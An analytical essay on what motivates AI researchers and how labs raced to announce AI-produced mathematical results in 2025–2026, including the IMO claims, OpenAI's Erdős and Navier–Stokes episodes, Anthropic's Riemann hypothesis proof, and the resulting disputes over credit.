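In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to staff a new AI laboratory with researchers from its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. How researchers respond to offers that large should show a lot about what they want.

Several OpenAI researchers accepted Meta's offers. The best known was Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, whom Meta made chief scientist of its new lab. In August a Fortune headline reported Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic employees were refusing $100 million from Meta, and that he wasn't matching the offers to keep them. Amodei had good reason to publicise the refusals, since they made Anthropic look like a place that people don't leave for money. At least one person did move from Anthropic to Meta that summer, an engineer who had previously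 worked at Meta for eleven years.

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a Meta package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta in October after all. Outsiders don't know what changed, so neither decision alone shows much about his motives.

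Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The Information in July 2025 that recruits used to ask how large a part of the company they would run, but now asked for the fewest people reporting to them and the most GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He was advertising Meta's chips, but the request is plausible, because someone with a small team and a lot of computing power can test their own ideas quickly and get most of the credit if one works. A curious person would want the same things, so the request is evidence that recruits have little interest in managing people, but weaker evidence of whether curiosity or prestige motivates them.

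In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a leader of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the two departures came within two days and that Google had earlier paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back. Neither that article nor Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) gives a reason for either move.

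On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. One of them, Oriol Vinyals, had led Gemini with him, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, reported that the two left on the day Google named a new head for the project. Nolan reports that Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Google invested in the startup and agreed to supply its computing power, so the founders gained independence without giving up the resources of a large company.

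Dean joined Google in 1999 as roughly its thirtieth employee, and Shazeer presumably made a lot of money from the $2.7 billion deal, so a bigger salary probably doesn't explain what either of them did. Dean's explanation suggests he wanted control over what his team worked on, which he could use to pursue curiosity, a mission or prestige. Jumper already had the highest honour a scientist can expect, and he still moved to Anthropic, which was competing to build the strongest models. He may have wanted to be part of another great result, or he may have thought Anthropic was a better place to do careful work.

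### How to read a refusal

Stern's result gives a rough idea of how much a wish to publish could explain. Someone who would accept 20 percent less pay to be able to publish should leave for any secretive employer that offers over 25 percent more, and should readily accept ten times their current pay. Researchers who refuse such offers either care about something far more than Stern's average biologist cared about publishing, or have so much money that the extra hardly matters. They also can't have stayed for the right to publish, because their labs had already become secretive.

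Company shares are the most obvious alternative explanation. An employee with shares worth $30 million might expect them to be worth $150 million in four years. If leaving meant losing those shares, the employee would expect to earn more by staying than by accepting $100 million to leave. Such hopes were plausible in 2025, when Anthropic's valuation rose from about $62 billion in March to $183 billion in September. Some of the people who refused Meta may have made the more profitable choice, even if they sincerely gave other reasons.

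Those other reasons lead to different behaviour later. People who stayed for the money should become easier to hire away once they have sold their shares. People who believe in a lab's mission should stay even when a rival overtakes the lab, but leave if they think it has betrayed that mission. People who want prestige should stay through policy changes but leave when the lab falls behind. People who are loyal to their colleagues should leave in groups, as Dean and his three co-founders did.

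By these standards, the moves of 2026 are fairly consistent with prestige as a motive. Shazeer and Jumper left Google when its next flagship model was late, and both went to labs that were at least as strong. But the delay may also have brought frustrations that would make anyone want to leave, and two people are too few to show a pattern. Nobody seems to have published a convincing study, which would follow hundreds of researchers and compare those who had shares to sell with those who didn't.

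Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 4 percent of its market value on the day of the August announcements, or about $175 billion by Huxiu's estimate. Investors were also reacting to model delays and to Demis Hassabis giving up the daily management of DeepMind, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to Dean's departure. But if investors take a famous researcher's exit as bad news, a company has a financial reason to give that researcher whatever they want, including credit.

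### From papers to membership of a team

The refusals make more sense if a researcher can get credit without publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach suggested that as scientists began to respect commercial achievements, those who published mainly for recognition might accept patents in place of papers and move toward more secretive work. Patents would not be a substitute for those who wanted to share knowledge. In AI, helping to build a leading model seems to play the role they expected of patents. It impresses other researchers and doesn't require anyone to reveal the method.

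ChinaTalk's notes on the 2024 Liang interview quote the AI researcher Noam Brown on Sholto Douglas, who had then been in the field for only a year and a half. Brown said that people in AI knew Douglas was one of the most important people behind Gemini's success. People who could offer him a job evidently knew this, although outsiders could not have learned it from a paper.

Individual credit used to be much more public. The 2017 transformer paper had eight authors, and a footnote described what each had contributed, so readers could see which parts were Shazeer's. OpenAI's GPT-4 report groups more than 250 people by the kind of work they did, but its preferred citation lists only "OpenAI" as the author. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model divides about 200 authors into core contributors and others, and lists each group alphabetically by first name. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has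 more than 3,000 authors.

A long author list reduces what a researcher can gain from working harder. Suppose a major result is worth 100 units of credit, and one person's extra effort raises the team's chance of reaching it first by one percentage point, which is generous in a large team. That effort is worth an eighth of a unit to that person if eight authors share the credit equally, and about 0.0003 units if 3,000 do.

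In practice readers don't divide credit equally. They may remember the two or three famous names, as Merton's Matthew effect predicts, or they may give everyone some standing for being on the team. Suppose each member of the winning team gets 5 units, however large the team is. The same extra effort is then worth 0.05 units, but moving from a lab with a 10 percent chance of winning to one with a 40 percent chance is worth 1.5 units, thirty times as much. If credit works like this, most people have a much stronger reason to join the leading lab than to work harder where they are.

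People whose contributions are known within the field are an exception, since they can still gain or lose a lot by what they do. Their reputations spread by word of mouth, which favours people with many contacts, as in Rubin and Schneider's simulations of how news of a discovery travels. A lab has some reason to keep quiet about who did what, because rival recruiters could use a list of its best people. DeepSeek's managers seem to prefer shared credit. In the 2026 meeting Liang repeatedly described his staff as ordinary people who succeeded through teamwork, and did not want anyone to glorify particular researchers.

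Scientific credit could put pressure on managers even if profits were lower. If researchers want to belong to the leading team, a lab that falls behind is likely to lose some of its best people, which makes it harder to catch up. Its managers then have a reason to release a strong model soon, whether or not it will make money. But the same researchers ask for enormous amounts of computing power, and a lab that can no longer pay for it would have trouble keeping them with credit alone.

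## What races to publish and announce show

If researchers want to belong to the leading team, a lab has reason to publicize its lead. AI researchers claim priority through dated preprints, benchmark scores, short social media posts and model launches. Unlike a preprint, a post can give only the conclusion, with no argument for other people to attack. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two posts from July 2026 that each announced in one sentence that a conjecture was false. One conjecture was 30 years old and the other was 153.

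Benchmark scores can also mislead. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 model ranked near the top of a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower. Model launches are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's yearly developer conference. The timing probably drew customers' and researchers' attention away from Google.

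Mathematical results are more useful evidence of competition for prestige because labs don't sell theorems. The labs have raced to announce these results since the summer of 2025, and the problems caused by haste have gradually shifted from plain mistakes to missing credit and unreadable proofs.

### The quarrel over early preprints

In June 2017 Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published a scathing blog post about a new preprint from a well-known laboratory in Montreal. The preprint used a pair of competing neural networks to produce text, and its title described this as the generation of natural language. Goldberg objected that many of the sentences weren't grammatical and that the claims went far beyond the results. He used the term "flag-planting" for the wider habit of posting an unfinished result under a broad title, after which anyone who does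 the work properly has to cite it as the original. He said he cared because people take such papers seriously when they come from a famous lab.

Yann LeCun and others defended quick posting, arguing that ideas spread much faster through preprints than through peer review and that readers can sort out the weak papers afterwards. Fast posting helps other researchers, but if Gross is right that readers decide who was first, a broad title from a famous group can win credit that the contents don't deserve.

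Later that year the main professional society in Goldberg's field, the Association for Computational Linguistics, told authors not to post preprints between one month before a submission deadline and the decision. The rule's main aim was to stop reviewers from finding out who had written a paper. The society dropped it in early 2024, so authors can again post at any time. Some labs now skip the preprint servers as well and put papers in their own online repositories.

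### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had an experimental model attempt them. Scientific American reported that both models solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind announced its score on 21 July.

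The companies disagreed about what the organisers had asked for. Demis Hassabis said the Olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, said his team hadn't been in touch with the board. He had told one organiser about the plan, who asked him only to wait until after the ceremony, which he did. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* mentions that another company, Harmonic, was expected to publish on 28 July, which suggests that at least some companies thought they had been asked to wait longer.

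Google had the Olympiad's own markers grade its answers, while OpenAI used three former medallists. OpenAI published its solutions and nobody seems to have found a serious mistake in them, so the hurry probably didn't reduce accuracy. But it meant outsiders had to take the score on trust at first, and it drew attention away from the students.

In return, OpenAI was first by two days. Structural biologists who finished within a month of the winner lost no citations. If AI is at all similar, a two-day lead with an equal score brought OpenAI very little benefit, and AI researchers, like biologists, may race hard for a small gain.

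OpenAI hurried its announcement even though it said it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. This is one of the signs of a wish for credit, but the news could also have reassured investors or helped OpenAI keep staff while Meta was trying to hire them. The researchers' account sounds more like ambition than marketing. Alex Wei, a member of the team, told Scientific American that they had seen results improve and "felt like we had a shot". They began preparing only a few months before the contest.

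### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact the model had found the solutions in papers that were already published. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and Hassabis publicly called the episode embarrassing.

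Finding forgotten papers is useful, and OpenAI could have announced that it had done that. An email to Bloom would probably have prevented the mistake. If nobody had noticed, OpenAI would have received credit that belonged to the researchers who wrote the papers.

A wish for customers could explain a false boast as well as a wish for prestige could. OpenAI's later behaviour is slightly more informative. In February 2026 it posted a model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, warning that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May its model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, it privately asked Timothy Gowers, Will Sawin and several other mathematicians to check the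 proof before announcing it. OpenAI evidently cared what mathematicians thought of it, though this may be because the approval of leading mathematicians impresses other people and is therefore useful in advertising.

An article on Gary Marcus's Substack, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, warned against reading too much into the result. It argued that if the model were brilliant in general, OpenAI would do better to show it saving money for the kinds of companies OpenAI wants as customers. This is a fair doubt about the model, and it also makes mathematics a slightly odd choice for a lab that wants only sales, although a famous conjecture attracts more press coverage than faster invoicing software would.

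### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results from a model it was still developing. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that Anthropic had announced new cryptographic weaknesses a few days earlier and that it was now "OpenAI's turn to flex". He also noticed that OpenAI gave the cost of its successes but not how many problems it had spent money on and failed to solve.

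The announcement had an obvious commercial side. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI used it to introduce the name of its next model family, Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI again advertised the model's work on open problems when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

The proofs held up better than OpenAI's press release, which said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. One proof, about packing balls in high-dimensional spaces, depended on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. Another combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).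 Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit people, and he blamed "the big PR machine". OpenAI corrected the press release and promised small updates to the paper.

Fournier-Facio's explanation is more plausible than deliberate theft, because a lab hiding its sources would be unlikely to publish 249 pages for experts to search. It also suggests that the announcement reflected two motives. Mathematicians who want their colleagues' respect have reason to cite them carefully, while a publicity department gains from making it sound as if no one had worked on the problem before.

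### The 372 problems of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, from number theory to mathematical physics. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the collection in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported success on about 9 percent of them.

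One paper made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros in question all lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that every one lies exactly on the line at ½. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond ⅞ and therefore, by symmetry, none below ⅛.

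This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the standard prediction. The new bound is roughly *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would lower it to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, the error could be up to about 10¹⁴ under the new bound, but only up to about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) that a human who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

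OpenAI published its results before it had finished checking them. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives the same figure, based on 300 formalised results and 719 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers and repaired fourteen. That is a low rate for new mathematics, but nobody could have read most of the papers in four days. Some results also depend on others in the same release. A proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relied on two other papers that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed.

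Haste did more damage to the writing. In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had read the proof of a conjecture she had worked towards for much of her career. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and the citations often irrelevant. As far as Aaronson could tell, almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. OpenAI more or less conceded the point in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, where it promised better citations and explanations in future releases and said it would fund workshops to help people understand the results.

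Mathematicians' first responses, collected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), were divided. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a trick from his own work in two of the solutions, and concluded that mathematicians should greatly expand their idea of what they do. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject. Henry Wilton wrote that OpenAI "will happily wash away our community's structures to further their financial interests". He objected that the papers had no named authors and had not been submitted to journals, and that OpenAI hadn't explained how it chose the problems or how often it failed. The last complaint was partly mistaken, since OpenAI did publish how many problems it had attempted. But it gave the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs.

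The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson wanted the companies to behave better, but he thought the group's position was untenable because anyone may try to solve an open problem. He also suspected that the objectors were defending their own careers more than the public interest. His suspicion has some merit because, in Merton's terms, an open problem is a chance to earn the only property a scientist can have, and OpenAI had used up hundreds of those chances in a day.

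The release does quite well on the test of spending on results with no sale value. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. OpenAI had found a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. The results took little money to produce, though. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of use of the best chatbot it sells, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If every failed attempt cost as much as a success, attempting all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the $100 million that Meta reportedly offered individual researchers. Training the model was the expensive part, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to do that.

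OpenAI also had commercial reasons to test its model on the problems. It says it needs to test its unreleased models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a belief in industry that mathematics is part of the route to general intelligence. These reasons explain the work better than its publication, since OpenAI could have tested the model in private, or waited until it had formalised the other results and fixed the citations. By publishing early, it secured credit for hundreds of solutions that a rival might soon have found. The missing names suggest that OpenAI wanted this credit for the company, because researchers who aren't named have little to show colleagues elsewhere.

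### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's partial result. He told the story in a four-page note on his website, which Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) summarises. The proof came together late on a Sunday night. Anthropic was due to go public that week, so he messaged Dario Amodei to ask about "my ability to announce". The shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, and he announced the proof on Friday.

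According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically. A famous proof is good publicity for a company whose shares have just gone on sale, but a lab that cared only about the sale would have preferred to announce the proof beforehand, when the news could have raised the share price. American securities law restricts what a company may say while it is selling new shares, which may be why he had to wait.

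For almost five days, Alpöge and Anthropic held back one of the most famous results in mathematics, while OpenAI, which had published the best partial result, could have finished its own proof. Alpöge knew of this risk because OpenAI had started on the Navier–Stokes problem in September after hearing rumours of work that turned out to be partly his, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* reports. If they waited because of the share sale, Anthropic put its finances ahead of being first.

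Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a full written argument, and said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) cites a report that the Lean community has confirmed the proof. So the early announcement didn't make the result less accurate, but it left mathematicians with a proof they couldn't read. Kontorovich told the Associated Press that he accepted the computer verification but didn't yet understand why the hypothesis was true. Other people can write the explanation without finding the proof again, so this problem is easier to fix than a rushed protein structure.

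### Two proofs in one day

Three days later the labs came closer to a pure priority race. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is easy to compute. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, and Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, *n*. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

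Anthropic proved that the number of steps grows at least as fast as e^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power *n*^*k*, which equals e^(*k* log *n*), but Anthropic's is stronger. OpenAI published its weaker result hours after Anthropic. The wish for credit gave it a reason to publish that day, which customers and curiosity did not, because a proof that appeared a month later would have looked like a follow-up rather than an independent discovery.

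This is the best example so far of labs speeding up when a rival is close, although OpenAI may have planned to publish that day anyway. Investors comparing the two labs might also have noticed if only one had a proof. The labs hurried the announcement of finished work, which is much easier than hurrying the research. Both proofs came with Lean versions, so the rush doesn't seem to have made them less reliable.

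### Who gets the Clay prize

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The Straits Times reports that the rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but didn't award the prize. It said its rules date from a time when computer checking was far less developed, but their principles still hold: a solution must be correct, and mathematicians must broadly accept it because they understand it. It also defended the "unhurried nature" of the process.

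Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, so the money can hardly matter to it, but the recognition might. A Lean file posted on a Friday isn't enough to earn that recognition, and Alpöge has said he plans to write the proof up properly. If somebody else explains it first, the institute will have to decide how to divide the credit between the person who announced the proof and the person who made it understandable.

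## A worked case: the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026

Ten weeks before Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI solved another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids move. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved it, and finished in five days. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, who had spent about a year on closely related problems but had not solved this one. Both sides then published dated accounts, so we can follow the race almost day by day. It is also a rare case where a lab hurried the research itself and not just the announcement.

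### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid, which they treat as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. A second equation, ∇·*u* = 0, prevents the fluid from being compressed.

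The term (*u*·∇)*u* makes the problem hard. It multiplies the velocity by how the velocity varies from place to place, so fast flow can produce faster flow. A simpler equation shows the danger. If a speed *v* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *v*², then *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time 1. Subtracting a term for friction may or may not prevent this. If the rate is *v*² − 2*v*, the speed dies away, but if it is *v*² − *v*/2, it still becomes infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians call becoming infinite in this way a singularity, or "blow-up". They wanted to know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can blow up despite its viscosity. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would be a failure of the equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that it would have no immediate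 practical consequences.

The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, a fluid can blow up in those same two settings, and an outside force is allowed as long as it is smooth. OpenAI proved C and D for a fluid with an outside force acting on it, so A and B could still be true.

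C would be easy without the smoothness requirement, because anyone could choose a velocity that blows up and let *f* be whatever balances the equation. Usually that force becomes infinite too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a shrinking vortex, which stretches thin as it spins faster. The terms for the fluid's motion become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. For example, if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the energy in that region halves.

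Buckmaster and Alpöge worked mainly on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity, or internal friction, set to zero. They proved that solutions to the Euler equations and two related systems can blow up under a smooth force. They believed they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but Lean had not finished checking it. OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any force.

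| | No viscosity (Euler) | Viscosity (Navier–Stokes) |
|---|---|---|
| With a smooth outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI (the prize problem) |
| With no outside force | OpenAI | Neither |

Both efforts relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They add infinitely many layers of flow, each harmless by itself, to produce a blow-up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but their combined force was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that these two were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

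### From a rumour to a proof

Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for the mathematics, and OpenAI's Astra model only to check and write up the results. They obtained the Euler result on 15 August and verified it in Lean on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof the most horrendous he had ever read, so they began rewriting it to make it readable before publishing.

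On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model, which soon did unusually well on mathematics. On Tuesday 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two of the Clay problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The rumour was badly garbled. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace it in a post included in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from the time. The OpenAI employees spreading it could not name a source outside OpenAI. Glazer learned that in the original version Claude had proved that fluids always stay smooth, which is the opposite of what Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to show.

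On Thursday 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. He had heard the rumour, and someone had tipped off Alpöge that OpenAI had heard of their progress. Buckmaster explained that the work was a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project, and that they would publish soon. The mathematician asked for details, to avoid competing, and offered computing power. OpenAI's agents had been running for a day or two by then, but Buckmaster said he did not learn of the company's proof until Sunday.

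OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started, and Lean verification took another 17 hours. On Sunday Buckmaster had two calls with OpenAI researchers, which went badly. Just before midnight on Monday he released the pair's three papers and a four-page statement about how OpenAI had treated the two of them. OpenAI published its proof the next morning, 8 September.

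About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved the problem. OpenAI gave some groups the smooth versions of the problem and others the blow-up versions. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem, which OpenAI had included as an easier target. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. People therefore made important choices, although agents did the mathematics.

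Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that executives put the cost at "millions of dollars". Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reached the same figure by applying the public price of GPT-6 Astra to the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote across all the problems they attempted. At that price, the 130 billion tokens written for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The $1 million prize would not have covered the cost, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim it.

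### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI started because of the rumour. Altman said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Clay problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work, and about what its researchers proposed on Sunday.

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had used a smooth force, the approach he and Alpöge had quietly chosen. He knew of almost nobody else working on that approach, and he didn't think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. The pair had also put all their drafts into Codex. He said he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and got no answer. But he also said, "I do not know whether our data was used", and that he was accusing nobody.

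OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differed significantly. At a press briefing, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, said that the company had solved the Euler problem by totally different means but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

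The similarity is weak evidence of copying. Statements C and D allow a force, so anyone who tried all four statements would have tried a forced blow-up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their strategy, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If OpenAI heard the same version of the rumour as Glazer, it pointed towards the wrong answer. But we don't know exactly what OpenAI's researchers had heard.

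OpenAI's statements about the data changed within two days. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that on Wednesday OpenAI told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the roughly ten months of work before it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released the material behind this finding or the agents' full logs, so outsiders can't check it.

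The dispute over authorship is easier to follow because the two accounts overlap. Buckmaster said OpenAI made him two offers. In the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result a day later. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and credit OpenAI's model with solving the problem. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author and complained that Alpöge's job at Anthropic was the obstacle. Buckmaster declined both offers.

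In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replied that he had "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. They had been discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and Bubeck had remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster and Bubeck may be describing the same offer, but Buckmaster saw the paper as the completion of a joint project, while Bubeck saw it as OpenAI's result.

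Buckmaster also said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck said he had meant to ask why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. He apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had taken the remark back immediately. Altman defended the whole team, saying they had acted with "integrity and generosity". No independent inquiry has established which account of the calls is right.

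### The Fields medallists' declaration and Gowers's reply

On Friday 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on mathematics and AI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced it on social media and invited others to sign (Tao, 2026). The signatories described a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. They argued that solving problems is a means to human understanding, and that mass-producing AI proofs could damage the culture that creates that understanding (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

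Tao had made a similar argument on 3 September, before he knew of OpenAI's effort. He used Navier–Stokes as an example of a problem that an AI company might solve privately with enormous computing power while adding little to mathematics. Hard problems are useful partly because people invent new ideas while failing to solve them, and Tao compared the unsolved problems that predate AI to a non-renewable resource. His criticism is credible partly because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

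Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to the idea that understanding is the primary goal and solving problems only a tool. He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thought mathematics had benefited from having both, and did not want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He also worried that mathematicians would become bitterly divided.

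Gowers disclosed that OpenAI gives him free use of its best models and early access to some of them, but has never paid him. The success of language models has removed one of the main motivations for his research group in Cambridge, which had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He agreed with the signatories that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he had tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered some useful facts about sequences instead.

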